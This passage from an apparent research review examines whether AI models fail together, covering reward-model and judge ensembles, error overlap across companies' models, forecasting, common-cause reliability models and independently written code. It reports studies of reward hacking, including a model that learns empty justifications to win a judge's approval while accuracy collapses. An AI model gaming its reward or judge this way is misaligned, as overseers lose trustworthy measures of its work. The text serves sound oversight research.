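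Afrin and Shihab prove that this blind spot is unavoidable. Suppose all five judges give list answers an extra point. Either lists really are one point better, or all five judges overrate them by one point. The scores are identical in both cases, and so is every measure of disagreement calculated from them. Distinguishing the two cases requires outside evidence of quality or further assumptions about the judges.

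### Two studies with different conclusions

Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023) reached a more optimistic conclusion in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*. Instead of people, they used a 7-billion-weight "gold" reward model, trained on human preferences, to label the training data and evaluate the results. They then fine-tuned five much smaller reward models from one checkpoint, varying only the starting values of the final layer and the order of the data. In some experiments, they flipped 25% of the labels at random to imitate disagreement among people.

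In best-of-n selection with up to 12,500 candidates, ensembles that used the minimum or a variance penalty showed no overoptimisation. Their final gold score was up to about 30% higher than the average single reward model's without label noise, and up to about 75% higher with it. Ensembles that used the mean overoptimised when the labels were noisy. In reinforcement learning, the minimum and the variance penalty eliminated overoptimisation when Coste and colleagues added a penalty of 0.01 for moving away from the starting model. A single reward model needed a penalty 20 times as large, which noticeably reduced performance.

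During reinforcement learning with noisy labels, the variance among the five scores rose about 2.5-fold when training used the mean, but only by about 20% when it used the variance penalty. The penalty thus kept the language model close to responses on which the reward models agreed. That is a good strategy if agreement on those responses means that the scores are right.

Several differences may explain why Eisenstein and colleagues were less optimistic than Coste and colleagues. Coste and colleagues measured quality with the gold model, so a flaw that it and the small models all overrated counted as an improvement. Their random label flips probably also produced more of the errors that an ensemble can cancel, because random flips don't favour any particular feature, while people can consistently prefer longer answers. Eisenstein and colleagues used human preferences and inspected the responses,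 which exposed problems that a rising score would have hidden.

Coste and colleagues tracked the score throughout each run, while Eisenstein and colleagues trained roughly to convergence at each penalty strength. Eisenstein and colleagues argue that a language model partway through a run may not yet have exploited the reward model as far as it could at that distance from its starting point.

*Uncertainty Estimation for Language Reward Models* (Gleave and Irving, 2022) had earlier reported a negative result for a different use of ensembles. It tested whether disagreement reveals which comparisons a reward model gets wrong, so that people could label those first. Gleave and Irving fine-tuned the members from one small language model to predict which of two summaries people preferred, giving each member a random final layer and a different random half of the data.

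For each label, they drew 16 unlabelled comparisons and chose the one on which the members' predictions varied most. After 4,096 labels, the reward model was no more accurate than one trained on randomly chosen comparisons. They then measured the errors using labels from a reward model trained on all the data. The rank correlation between disagreement and error was 0.25 with three members and at most 0.36 with 42, so disagreement explained at most 13% of the variation in error.

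Gleave and Irving suspected that the members were too similar because they shared a checkpoint, and proposed training several language models separately. Eisenstein and colleagues later found support for this, as separately pretrained reward models differed more and formed more useful ensembles. But Eisenstein and colleagues tested whether combining scores led to better responses, not whether disagreement predicted errors. The image experiments showed that averaging can help even when disagreement is a poor warning signal, so Coste and colleagues' results do not contradict Gleave and Irving's.

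### Reward and judge ensembles since 2024

Much of the later work on reward-model ensembles tries to reduce the computing resources they need. *Scalable Ensembling For Mitigating Reward Overoptimisation* (2024) gave one reward model three output layers on a shared network. In reinforcement learning, it performed about as well as three full reward models. According to *UMM-RM* (2025), an ensemble of small low-rank corrections to one network (LoRA) works better against reward hacking than an ensemble of separate output layers. The members of these ensembles share most of their weights, so they lack the separate pretraining that helped most in Eisenstein and colleagues' experiments.

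*Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (2026) proves that if a reward model's preferences are close to the true ones on the starting model's responses, the gains from optimising against it carry over to the true reward. Averaging several reward models can bring their combined score closer to the true reward, but only as far as their errors cancel. *OneTrans-GSR* (2026) describes a system for ranking lists of items, whose reward models have different starting weights and train on different batches of data. The system lowers scores on which the models disagree, but the paper acknowledges that any bias they all share remains.

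Afrin and Shihab tested whether more sophisticated ways of combining judges could beat a plain average. A small language model wrote 32 answers to each of 120 school mathematics problems, and panels of up to five judges picked one answer per problem. Averaging five judges' assessments gave a correct answer for 10.0% of problems, compared with 7.5% for the best single judge, but the difference could be due to chance. No other rule did reliably better than the plain average, including one that weighted judges by their measured error correlations.

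About 37% of the problems had a correct answer among the 32, so the judges together missed a correct answer in roughly three quarters of the problems where one was available. The language model solved only 3% of problems in a single attempt, so this is a hard test and may not represent stronger systems.

Yue and Vance (2026), in *Blind Spots Travel, Knowledge Stays Home*, show how training can greatly amplify an error that judges share. They trained two language models of 7 to 8 billion weights to answer factual questions or say "I don't know", with other language models as judges. They set some judges to accept only 35% of the untrained model's answers, so that the trained model would learn to abstain when unsure. These judges often rejected correct answers about the capitals of former states, such as the Ottoman Empire.

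After training with one strict judge, a Llama model refused to name 98% of the former-state capitals it had known, on questions it had never trained on. When Yue and Vance prevented it from saying "I don't know", it answered 94% of them correctly. Only 12 of the 750 training questions asked about former-state capitals that the model already knew, and the judge had rejected 11 of those 12 answers. When Yue and Vance edited only the verdicts on those 12 answers by hand, the refusal rate on new questions rose from 31% with none rejected to 97% with all rejected.

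Combining judges did not help. When one of four judges rejected a correct answer, at least two of the other three also rejected it 76% to 88% of the time. The strict threshold explains part of this overlap, because it makes each judge reject many correct answers. But a majority vote of five judges, set to the same strictness, rejected 10 or 11 of the 12 training answers and caused the two language models to refuse 85% and 95% of the capitals they had known. The models lost only 19% and 50% of those capitals when random rejections made them abstain equally often.

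By contrast, when a lenient judge rewarded a single wrong answer, the language model memorised it for that question, but only about 9% of the effect carried over to new questions. Reinforcement learning thus amplified the errors that followed a pattern, which were the errors the judges shared.

Rentschler and Roberts (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation*, found a similar failure with judges that were too easily persuaded. They trained a 4-billion-weight Qwen model on school mathematics problems. The reward was the probability that a judge would answer yes to the question "Is the answer correct?". When the model judged its own answers, its accuracy rose from about 30% to over 90%, but after much longer training, accuracy collapsed while the reward kept rising. The model had learned to write empty justifications that made the judge answer yes.

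They then averaged the judgements of four models, the Qwen model itself and three fixed ones from other developers. The reward rose more smoothly, but accuracy still collapsed late in training because the model found phrases that most judges accepted. Showing a single judge the correct answers to some training problems worked better. Accuracy stayed stable with 10% of the answers revealed and fell only slightly with 1%. However, these problems have exact numerical answers, and such a reference is harder to provide for open-ended tasks like summarising a post or giving advice.

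## Language models built by different companies

Language models from different companies seem a natural choice for a diverse ensemble because they have separate pretraining runs and development teams. It is hard to test whether they fail together on unfamiliar inputs, though, because outsiders rarely know what a company's model was trained on and so usually cannot tell which questions are in-distribution and which are off-distribution.

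*Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) describes two errors that dataset shift could cause. A model may wrongly answer whether a pound of feathers weighs more than a pound of lead because the question may be rare in training text. A model may also miscount the letters in a word. But reasoning models, which write out intermediate steps before answering, count letters correctly, so the models that fail may simply be weaker.

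Most researchers measure how much models' errors overlap on public benchmarks, whose questions may or may not be familiar to the models. They mainly use either the rate at which two models give the same answer when both are wrong, or an agreement score that corrects for accuracy. These studies show how diverse the models are on benchmark questions, but not how that diversity changes under shift.

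### How often models give the same wrong answer

Kim and colleagues used answers from two public leaderboards. Hugging Face's covers 349 models and 12,032 questions, most with ten options. Stanford's HELM covers 71 models and 14,042 questions with four options. When two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 42% of the time on Hugging Face and 60% of the time on HELM. Picking wrong options at random would give 13% and 33%. Every pair of models on Hugging Face and 97.5% of pairs on HELM agreed more often than chance.

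Models from different companies can be very similar. Google's text-unicorn and Writer's palmyra-x-v3 were both wrong on about 22% of the HELM questions, and on those they gave the same wrong answer 99.9% of the time. Kim and colleagues knew of no publicly stated relationship between the two.

They then used regression to find which pairs of models agree most when both are wrong. The Hugging Face regression also included other model features, which the table omits.

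| Effect on agreement when both wrong | Hugging Face | HELM |
|---|---|---|
| Starting value (average accuracy, different companies) | 0.398 | 0.602 |
| Same company | +0.066 | +0.022 |
| Same base architecture | +0.076 | not available |
| First model one standard deviation more accurate | +0.014 | +0.055 |
| Second model one standard deviation more accurate | +0.013 | +0.054 |
| Both more accurate, additional effect | +0.023 | +0.026 |
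| Share of variation explained | 34% | 61% |

On HELM, the predicted agreement between two models from different companies is 0.74 when both are one standard deviation more accurate than average. It is 0.62 for two models of average accuracy from the same company. On Hugging Face, where most models have openly available weights, a shared company and architecture matter more for agreement than accuracy does.

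Agreement when both models are wrong can rise even as joint failures become rarer. Suppose two weak models each err on 40% of questions, err together on 25%, and give the same wrong answer in half of those cases. Two stronger models each err on 10%, err together on 7%, and give the same wrong answer in 80% of those cases. The stronger models back each other up better because they fail together less often. But comparing the two models' answers misses 56% of a strong model's errors, compared with 31% of a weak model's.

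Part of the rise with accuracy may come from the benchmarks. If the answer key is wrong on some questions, accurate models will agree on the true answer and be marked wrong together. An earlier study, *LLMs and the Madness of Crowds* (2024), found that 160 of the more than 12,000 questions in MMLU-Pro were missed by all 37 of its models. On these questions, the share of models choosing the most popular wrong answer ranged from about 23%, the level expected by chance, to 100%. A wrong answer key could explain the questions on which every model chose the same option, but not those on which the models' answers were scattered.

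Kim and colleagues also simulated hiring, with 20 language models rating 60 résumés against job descriptions. Each simulated firm interviewed the top quarter of applicants. When 20 firms each used a randomly chosen model, about 20% of applicants got no interviews. The share would be 0.3% if firms picked applicants at random and 75% if they all used the same model. A second or third model's rating is therefore far from independent of the first's. The 20% is not a joint failure rate, however, because accurate models should all reject an applicant who suits none of the jobs.

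### A similarity score that corrects for accuracy

Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, introduced a similarity score called CAPA that covers all questions, including those on which a model is right. An older measure, error consistency, counts two models as alike whenever both are right or both are wrong, so two models that are always wrong in different ways get a perfect score. CAPA counts different wrong answers as disagreement and uses the models' probabilities instead of only their top choices. Its formula is

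CAPA = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement).

Observed agreement is the probability that two models give the same answer if each picks at random according to its own probabilities. Chance agreement is

p₁p₂ + (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂) × average of 1/(K − 1),

where p₁ and p₂ are the average probabilities that the models give to the correct answer and K is the number of options. A score of 0 means that the models agree as often as independent models of the same accuracy would, and 1 means that they always agree.

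If each model gives one definite answer, chance agreement is 1 − d_ind, where d_ind is the independence baseline for disagreement. CAPA then equals 1 − d/d_ind, where d is raw disagreement. By this conversion, the image classifiers fine-tuned from one checkpoint would score about 0.67 on clean images and 0.63 on corrupted ones, and those from separate checkpoints would score about 0.55 and 0.50.

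Goel and colleagues computed CAPA for 130 language models on MMLU-Pro and BIG-Bench Hard, a set of difficult reasoning tasks. They sorted the models into five groups by accuracy and compared each model only with models in its group from other developers. Similarity rose strongly with accuracy. The trend was stronger among models fine-tuned to follow instructions, and using a different architecture, Mamba, did not seem enough to reverse it. The Mamba result agrees with the image experiments, in which changing the architecture alone added little diversity.

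Models also tend to give higher grades to models similar to themselves. Goel and colleagues had nine models judge free-text answers from 39 models without seeing the correct answers. A 72-billion-weight Qwen model judged a much smaller Qwen model to be right 71% of the time and a 70-billion-weight Llama model 67% of the time. On the multiple-choice version of the questions, the small Qwen model scored 41% and the Llama model 51%. The link between similarity and higher grades held across all nine judges after accounting for accuracy (partial correlations of 0.35 to 0.65). Kim and colleagues found the same kind of inflation when they used one model's answers as the answer key, because other models got credit for making the same errors.

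### Whether question difficulty explains the overlap

These comparisons assume that independent models of a given accuracy are equally likely to err on every question. Real questions differ in difficulty, and this alone makes errors overlap more. Suppose two models each have a 10% chance of missing any easy question and a 90% chance of missing any hard one, and half of the questions are hard. Each errs on 50% of questions, so the baseline predicts a joint failure rate of 25%. The actual rate is the average of 1% and 81%, or 41%, even though the models err independently on each question.

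Jo, Garg and Raghavan (2026), in *The Subjectivity of Monoculture*, show how much this matters. ("Monoculture" here means that models' outputs agree more than expected. Garg also worked on Kim and colleagues' study.) They reanalysed 72 models from HELM and 451 from Hugging Face using item response theory, a method from educational testing. In its simplest form, the probability that model j answers question i correctly is

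Φ(aᵢθⱼ + dᵢ),

where Φ converts a number into a probability using the bell curve, θⱼ is the model's ability, dᵢ is how easy the question is, and aᵢ is how sharply the question separates strong models from weak ones. They fitted these values to every answer option separately, which also allows for wrong options that tempt most models.

Most models' errors were strongly correlated, as in the earlier studies, when Jo and colleagues fixed difficulty (dᵢ) at zero. When they let it vary, the correlations shrank substantially, and some went from strongly positive to slightly negative.

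Some wrong options may be more tempting than others, which could explain much of Kim and colleagues' HELM result. If one wrong option on each question attracted three quarters of all wrong answers, two models that erred independently would give the same wrong answer 59% of the time when both were wrong. The observed rate was 60%.

But a baseline fitted to the models' own answers can hide errors they share because of how developers built them. When Jo and colleagues analysed only OpenAI's models from HELM, the models appeared nearly independent. Every question they missed together looked hard, because the analysis included no other models that might have answered it. The correlation among these models grew as the researchers added models from other companies. Random forests trained to predict people's incomes also seemed unrelated until the analysis included other kinds of model.

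*What Makes Something Hard(er)?* (2026) points out that a single model's errors reflect both a question's difficulty and that model's particular weaknesses. Measuring difficulty from people's answers could help separate the two, although people and models may find different questions hard.

Jo and colleagues also prove that a sufficiently flexible baseline can explain away any overlap. For any pattern of right and wrong answers, some set of hidden question features makes the models' answers independent once those features are known. An analyst must therefore decide in advance what the baseline may explain. Jo and colleagues recommend justifying that choice, repeating the analysis with other reasonable baselines and investigating any differences.

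Jo and colleagues could not tell whether the HELM models are independent or all alike, because the models differed mainly in overall ability. The Hugging Face models formed two clusters, which matched developer and model family better than strengths in particular subjects. The researchers conclude that some monoculture exists there.

Goel and colleagues had also considered whether difficulty explains why similarity rises with accuracy. They concluded that it does not, because similarity was only slightly higher on harder questions. Their check concerns that trend, not the overall level of similarity, which Jo and colleagues question.

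A smaller study found little overlap in models' errors beyond what question difficulty explained. In *Where Cross-Question Structure in LLM Errors Comes From*, Ali (2026) gave 24 models from ten families 500 MMLU questions in four versions, each with the options in a different order. The largest pattern that ability and difficulty could not explain was a preference for certain answer letters. One small Llama model chose "A" in 81% of its replies to the original versions, so it looked as if it knew the questions whose correct answer was A.

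When Ali counted a question as correct only if a model got all four versions right, a slight excess remained, at the edge of statistical significance. It disappeared when Ali kept only one model from each group of closely related models, such as Llama-3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B. In simulations, the test detected a second ability half as important as the first only about a fifth of the time, so it could easily have missed a moderate effect. Ali recorded only whether answers were right, so the study does not show how often models choose the same wrong answer.

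A joint failure rate of 41% is equally bad for someone who needs a backup, whichever baseline is right. The reason for the overlap matters when choosing a replacement, though. Changing suppliers will not help if the questions are hard for any model, but a model built differently might get some of them right if the overlap comes from similar training.

### Predicting which models will fail together

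Users of commercial models usually can't inspect their training, but they can compare the text that the models write. Tieman and Markou (2026), in *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, tested whether differences in that text predict which pairs share errors. They collected 50 responses to each of 100 open-ended prompts from 38 models, including some released in 2026. They then measured how much a file compressor saves by compressing two responses together. If C(x) is the compressed length of response x, and xy is the two responses joined, the distance is

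(C(xy) − min(C(x), C(y))) / max(C(x), C(y)).

If two responses each compress to 100 bytes and together compress to 150, the distance between them is 0.5. If they share more patterns and together compress to 110, it is 0.1. Some of this distance depends only on which characters the responses contain. Tieman and Markou estimated that part by shuffling the bytes of each response and removed it, leaving differences in how the models order their text. These differences can come from a model's training, but also from its instructions or sampling settings.

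They compared the result with the models' errors on ten benchmarks. They measured how often two models gave the same wrong answer, among cases where at least one was wrong, and corrected for chance. Models whose text differed more shared fewer errors. After accounting for ability and for differences in meaning, the rank correlation between text differences and shared errors was −0.22, with a 95% interval from −0.31 to −0.12. The correlation was negative on all ten benchmarks, although the interval excluded zero on only four. Differences in meaning alone did not predict shared errors.

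The relationship is too weak to be much help in choosing a particular pair, since a correlation of −0.22 accounts for about 5% of the variation in ranks. The chance-corrected overlap fell from 0.167 among the fifth of pairs with the most similar text to 0.086 among the fifth with the most different text. Even the most different pairs shared more errors than chance predicts. The correction allows for tempting wrong answers, which Tieman and Markou estimated from the other 36 models, but it uses each model's overall error rate, so variation in question difficulty could still create some of the excess. Their main result depends less on the chance baseline because it compares pairs with one another.

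### Forecasting events after training

Forecasting comes closest to testing models under a known shift in time, because a model can't have read about events that happened after its training ended. In *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, Spiro (2026) asked GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro for the probability of a "yes" on 568 questions from the forecasting platform Metaculus. A model's error on each question was its probability minus the outcome (1 for yes and 0 for no). The errors of GPT-4o and Claude correlated at 0.82, and each model's errors correlated with Gemini's at about 0.74 to 0.75.

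However, many of these events were not new to the models. Spiro collected the forecasts in 2025 on questions that resolved between 2019 and 2025, so some answers may have been in the training data. Spiro flagged 27.1% of the questions as probably leaked because all three models gave the right answer with over 95% confidence. Excluding them barely changed the average correlation, from 0.77 to 0.78. However, this filter doesn't exclude questions whose answer only one or two models had seen, or old questions on which the models were less certain. The study therefore only partly tests how well models forecast events that happened after they were trained.

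The correlation between models' errors also reflects chance, which no forecaster can avoid. Suppose two models forecast events that each have a 50% chance, and their forecasts vary independently around 50% with a standard deviation of 20 percentage points. Their errors still have a correlation of 0.86, because the same unpredictable outcomes affect both.

The Metaculus community's forecasts give a rough limit on how much of the models' error was bad luck. The community's mean squared error was 0.084, while the models' ranged from 0.161 to 0.183. If bad luck accounted for at most 0.084 of each model's squared error, the remaining errors had a correlation of at least about 0.5. The models thus seem to share mistakes that the community avoided. Some of these may come from missing news, since the models saw only the question and its background.

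All three models overestimated the chance of a "yes", by 7 to 14 percentage points on average. Before ChatGPT's release, the Metaculus community made its largest overestimates on similar topics, particularly technology. Spiro suggests that the models learned these biases from text written by people, which would explain why models from different companies share them. This evidence is weak because the comparison covers only five topics and the resemblance disappeared in later questions.

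Aitchison, Jeen and colleagues (2026), in *Diversity is the Strength of the AI Crowd*, ran a cleaner test, with 113 Metaculus tournament questions that resolved between May and July 2025. They tested Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4, Kimi K2.5 and a version of gpt-oss-120b that their company, Mantic, had fine-tuned for forecasting. All five models' training data ended before the tournament began. Each model received research on a question before forecasting it. The researchers measured diversity by Jensen–Shannon divergence, which here reflects how much two models' predicted probabilities differ, regardless of which model was right.

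GPT-5 and Kimi gave forecasts close to Gemini's, while those from Grok 4 and the fine-tuned model differed more. Aitchison and colleagues tried all 101 ways of dividing five forecasts among the models, with at most three from any one. The best combination used two forecasts from the fine-tuned model and one each from Gemini, GPT-5 and Grok 4. The next table shows how many points the best score falls when each model is excluded, on a scale where always answering 50% scores 0 and perfect forecasts score 100.

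| Model left out | Points lost |
|---|---|
| Grok 4 | about 1.7 |
| Fine-tuned gpt-oss-120b | about 0.6 |
| GPT-5 | under 0.1 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | under 0.1 |

Grok was only the third most accurate model on its own, so its value came mostly from differing from the others. These differences are small, and Aitchison and colleagues give no confidence intervals. They also used the same 113 questions to choose the best combination and to score it, which probably exaggerates its advantage. Their results suggest that some diversity between companies survives on events after training, but they can't show whether it grew or shrank because they did not test the same models on earlier events.

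Benchmark results on whether combining models helps are similarly mixed. *LLMs as a Jury* (2026) reports that agreement across model families identified correct answers better than a single model acting as a checker did. In *Consensus is Not Verification*, Denisov-Blanch, Kazdan and colleagues (2026) found no consistent gain from polling, even at 25 times the cost.

### What a direct test would require

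A direct test needs both familiar and unfamiliar questions, and a way to separate unfamiliarity from difficulty. Models' release dates make this possible even when their training data are secret. Researchers would test an older and a newer model from each of two companies, with training data ending in 2024 for the older models and 2025 for the newer ones. They would ask all four about events in both years, without web access. The 2025 events are unfamiliar only to the older models, so the newer models' answers would show whether the 2025 questions are harder in themselves.

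Suppose the older models each err on 15% of the questions about 2024 and 60% of those about 2025, and both err on the same question 7% of the time for 2024 and 42% for 2025. If their errors were independent, these joint failure rates would be 2% and 36%. The actual joint failure rate is six times as high for 2025 as for 2024, but it exceeds the rate expected from independent errors by about the same amount in both years (5 and 6 points). The shift has therefore made both models much less accurate without making their errors much more alike. If the newer models' joint failure rate barely changes between the two years, the shift is the likely cause of the older models' decline in accuracy.

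Researchers would also need to record how often the older models give the same wrong answer. Rotating the answer options would remove the effect of any preference for particular letters, and a baseline that accounts for question difficulty would show how much of the overlap is left to explain. A second version could use models whose training text is published, so that researchers could test shifts in subject or language as well as time.

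No published study appears to have tested whether current language models from different companies disagree more or fail together on unfamiliar inputs. Saxena and colleagues came closest by comparing 11 fine-tuned language models, whose agreement and accuracy followed matching linear trends. But those models were small by current standards, and the researchers defined the shift relative to the fine-tuning data rather than the pretraining data. They also did not report how often the models failed together.

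## What this means for using AI systems as backups for one another

A user who gives the same task to several AI systems can combine their answers by vote, or send the input to a person or a slower procedure when the answers differ.

An alarm that sounds when AI systems disagree can catch errors that a majority vote misses. Suppose five classifiers examine a scan from a new machine and four of them miss the tumour. The vote is wrong because it needs three correct answers, but the alarm sounds because one classifier disagrees with the rest. Growing disagreement under dataset shift therefore helps an alarm more than a vote. Neither method catches an error that all the systems share, such as when all five classifiers miss the tumour with high confidence.

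### The common-cause model

Engineers have the same problem with backup equipment. A second cooling pump protects a plant if the first one's bearing wears out, but not if a flood stops both. Engineers usually account for such events with Fleming's beta factor (β), the share of each part's failures that come from a cause striking the whole group. *Per-State Signatures and Mean Time-to-Failure* (2026) describes it as still the default in standards such as IEC 61508, which covers safety-related electronic systems. *Quantitative Evaluation of Common Cause Failures* (2022), a study of digital controls in nuclear plants, explains that a common-cause failure needs both a cause and a coupling factor, a condition that exposes several parts to that cause. For AI systems, the cause might be a misleading background in the training photographs, and the coupling factor would be training all the systems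 on those photographs.

To work out what a vote achieves, let each system fail on a share e of inputs. The common cause strikes on a share βe of inputs, and all the systems fail there. On the remaining inputs, each system fails independently at the rate

q = (e − βe) / (1 − βe),

which keeps its total error rate at e. If M(q) is the probability that at least three of five independent systems fail, then

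majority failure rate = βe + (1 − βe) × M(q).

If five systems each fail on 10% of inputs and their errors are independent (β = 0), the majority fails on about 0.9% of inputs. If half of each system's failures come from a cause common to all five (β = 0.5), that cause makes the majority fail on 5% of inputs. On the remaining inputs, each system fails 5.3% of the time, and three or more fail together only 0.13% of the time. The majority therefore fails on about 5.1% of inputs overall, so voting removes about half of one system's errors instead of more than nine tenths. Adding more systems can lower the failure rate by only about 0.1 percentage points, because the common cause affects them all.

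A β of 0.5 is realistic for some AI systems. *Who Audits Whom, on What Substrate, with What Evidence?* (Ghanem and Al-Bander, 2026) applies the beta factor to AI systems that audit other AI systems. It cites a finding that nine AI judges from seven model families were equivalent to roughly two independent votes. By the paper's formulas, that corresponds to a correlation of about 0.44 between the judges' errors, and to a β of about 0.46 if each judge errs on 10% of cases.

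The model's main weakness is its assumption that failures overlap only because of shared causes, which implies that systems with nothing in common would fail independently. Ghanem and Al-Bander point out that such systems can still miss the same hard inputs, as software engineers found decades ago with human-written programs.

### When a shift raises the error rate

Suppose a shift raises each system's error rate from 10% to 30%. The table shows how well a vote and an alarm work if β stays at 0.5, falls to 0.25 or rises to 0.75. The alarm sounds whenever the five systems disagree. The table assumes a yes-or-no task, so systems that are wrong on the same input give the same wrong answer.

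| Error rate of each system | β | Majority wrong | All five wrong, no alarm | Alarm sounds | Wrong when all five agree |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0 | 0.9% | 0.001% | 41% | 0.002% |
| 10% | 0.5 | 5.1% | 5.0% | 23% | 6% |
| 30% | 0 | 16.3% | 0.2% | 83% | 1% |
| 30% | 0.25 | 16.4% | 7.6% | 69% | 25% |
| 30% | 0.5 | 18.5% | 15.0% | 53% | 32% |
| 30% | 0.75 | 23.1% | 22.5% | 31% | 33% |

If β falls from 0.5 to 0.25 during the shift, the vote is only about two points more accurate than if β stays at 0.5. But there are half as many inputs on which all five models are wrong and no alarm sounds. However, a person has to look at 69% of inputs instead of 53%.

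The last column shows that agreement is not proof of a correct answer. Before the shift, with β at 0.5, a unanimous answer is wrong 6% of the time, compared with 10% for a single system's answer. After the shift, the figures are 32% and 30%, so agreement among the five no longer makes an answer more reliable. Independent failures usually make the systems disagree, which triggers the alarm, so nearly all the errors that remain among unanimous answers come from the common cause.

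Measured error rates give some idea of what β does in practice. For two systems with the same error rate e and a joint failure rate J, the model implies

β = (J − e²) / (e(1 − 2e + J)).

The earlier sections mostly give lower bounds on J, and therefore on β. For the two networks in the section on architectures, the lower bound on β falls slightly, from 0.49 on familiar images to 0.47 on snowy ones. For classifiers fine-tuned from separate checkpoints, it falls from 0.55 on clean images to 0.44 on corrupted ones. The true values in both cases could be higher and could follow a different trend. For networks that all learned the same shortcut, β after the shift is exactly 1 because every member fails on the same half of the images, so neither a vote nor an alarm gives any protection.

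### Programs written independently

N-version programming is an earlier software method for running several systems that do the same job. Separate teams write programs from one specification, and the programs vote on each output. If the programs fail independently, the vote should almost never fail.

*N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (Ron, Baudry and Monperrus, 2026) describes a 1986 experiment in which Knight and Leveson tested whether separately written programs fail independently. Twenty-seven programmers at two universities, working without communicating, each wrote a program to decide whether to launch an interceptor missile. On a million random inputs, two or more programs failed on the same input significantly more often than they would have if their failures were independent. A few kinds of mistake, mostly in the geometry, caused most of the joint failures.

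Eckhardt and Lee gave a theory of why this happens even when the programmers share nothing except the task. Let θ(x) be the probability that a randomly chosen programmer's version fails on input x. Two independently written versions both fail on x with probability θ(x)², and averaging over all inputs gives

joint failure rate = e² + variance of θ.

The variance in difficulty is zero only if every input is equally hard. In the example of easy and hard questions from the section on language models, the joint failure rate of 41% is the sum of e² (25%) and this variance (16%).

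Littlewood and Miller extended the theory to versions written by different methods. If different inputs are hard for each method, the variance becomes a covariance, which can be negative. Suppose method A fails on 90% of one half of the inputs and 10% of the other half, and method B does the reverse. Each fails on half of all inputs, but both fail on only 9%, compared with the 25% that independence predicts. Backups can therefore do better than they would if their failures were independent. The best backup is a system for which different inputs are hard, which is unlikely if the two systems were trained in similar ways.

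### Versions written by AI

Ron and colleagues repeated the 1986 experiment with AI coding agents in place of programmers. They combined five agent products, 23 models and three programming languages, and 48 of the resulting 69 programs passed the entry test of 200 inputs. On a million further inputs, two or more programs failed together 429 times, compared with the 115 times expected if their failures were independent. Changing the agent or the language did not eliminate these shared failures.

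Voting still reduced failures, from an average of 387 inputs for a single program to 131 for a group of three. Part of this gain came from outvoting one very bad program, which failed on 10,469 inputs and accounts for more than half of the single-program average. Ron and colleagues tried all 17,296 possible groups of three, and 68% of them never failed, compared with 56% of single programs.

A vote cannot correct a fault that most of a group shares. The published counts exactly match a pattern in which 18 programs fail on the same 419 inputs and two others fail together on a different 10. Many of the faulty programs tested whether three points fit inside a circle by using the circle that passes through all three, which is not always the smallest circle that contains them. Under this pattern, 5,406 groups (about 31% of all groups) contain at least two of the 18 programs and would return a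 wrong answer on all 419 inputs. In 4,590 of these groups, the third program is right, and its disagreement would set off an alarm. The other 816 (about 5% of all groups) consist entirely of programs with the shared fault and would give no warning.

*A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code* (Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues, 2026) covered more tasks, with 12 models, five programming languages and 224 programming-contest problems. After programs that failed basic tests were discarded, the remaining programs solved a problem completely 88% of the time, and a vote of five did so 91% of the time. This improvement was 44% of what independent failures would have given. When all five programs came from the same model, the figure was only 24%. Changing the prompt made almost no difference.

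A score that measures how far joint failures of the AI systems' programs exceed chance rose from 2.04 on ordinary tests to 3.39 on edge cases, such as inputs of the largest permitted size. Much of this increase could come from the number of tests, because the score grows with that number and each problem had 10 ordinary tests and about 21 edge cases. Even if the correlation between failures stayed the same, the additional tests would raise the score to about 3.0. The evidence that edge cases make the programs more alike is therefore weaker than the two scores suggest.

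Stronger models shared fewer failures with other models in this study, whereas Goel and colleagues found that more accurate language models were more alike on multiple-choice questions. The tasks may explain the difference. Weaker models often made the same simple mistakes, such as using a method too slow for large inputs, and the strongest models avoided these. Even so, the best pair of models was 97% reliable when voting, while the stronger model in that pair was 98% reliable alone.

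### Fifteen models on Colombian law

Voting also scored lower than the best single system in a test of legal knowledge. Manrique, Gutiérrez and colleagues (2026), in *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?*, gave 15 language models without internet access 305 multiple-choice questions on Colombian law. The majority vote scored 0.843, while the best model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, scored 0.905.

The vote did beat the average member, which scored about 0.75. But if 15 models of that accuracy erred independently, the majority would be right about 98% of the time. Manrique and colleagues found that models that missed a question chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average, and they conclude that better models and access to legal sources would improve reliability more than consensus would. As the previous section described, language models from different companies also give the same wrong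 answer more often than chance on other benchmarks.

Using disagreement as an alarm looks much better than voting on the same data. Of the 305 questions, all 15 models were right on 95, all were wrong on five, and they split on the other 205. The vote got about 48 questions wrong, and the alarm would have flagged at least 43 of these. If a lawyer then answered every flagged question correctly, at most five errors would remain, compared with 29 for the best model alone.

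However, the lawyer would have to answer at least 205 of the 305 questions, leaving at most 100 for the models. A smaller group of strong models would probably disagree less often, but might also miss more shared errors. The five questions that every model got wrong were unusual in ways a user might anticipate. In two, the right answer was an option such as "both" or "none of the above". One depended on a document the models did not receive, one was ambiguous, and one concerned a disputed legal doctrine.

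Only a few questions tested anything like a dataset shift. One was about a 2024 Constitutional Court ruling that Manrique and colleagues think came too late to be in the models' training data, and only one of the 15 models answered it correctly. If this happened on most questions about new rulings, the models' disagreement would still flag those questions, but their vote would nearly always be wrong. A single question can't establish that this pattern is common.

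### When the weaker systems outvote the best

A vote can also fail because some models are less reliable than others. Tunctürk, Papadopoulos and colleagues (2026), in *More Agents, More Reliable?*, had three models read chemicals' official hazard codes from images of a web page, with ten runs per model for each of nine chemicals. On chemicals with several codes, GPT-5-mini never failed, Gemini 2.5 Flash failed in 7 of 69 runs, and a small Qwen model failed in 30 of 70.

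Voting was clearly better than the weakest model but not clearly better than the best. Tunctürk and colleagues estimated a failure rate of 1.2% to 5.0% for the vote and 0.05% to 3.6% for GPT-5-mini. These ranges are probably too narrow because they are based on only nine chemicals. Tunctürk and colleagues attribute most of the vote's estimated risk to the two weaker models failing together and outvoting the strongest.

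Tunctürk and colleagues also account for failures in the voting step, such as software faults. If this step fails on some share of inputs, the whole system fails on at least that share, however good its members are. When the share was 5%, the low end of the vote's estimated failure rate rose to about that of the middle model, and most of the benefit of voting was gone. Sending disagreements to a person avoids this step, but the person can also make mistakes, and they did not test this arrangement.

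### Training several systems on the same data

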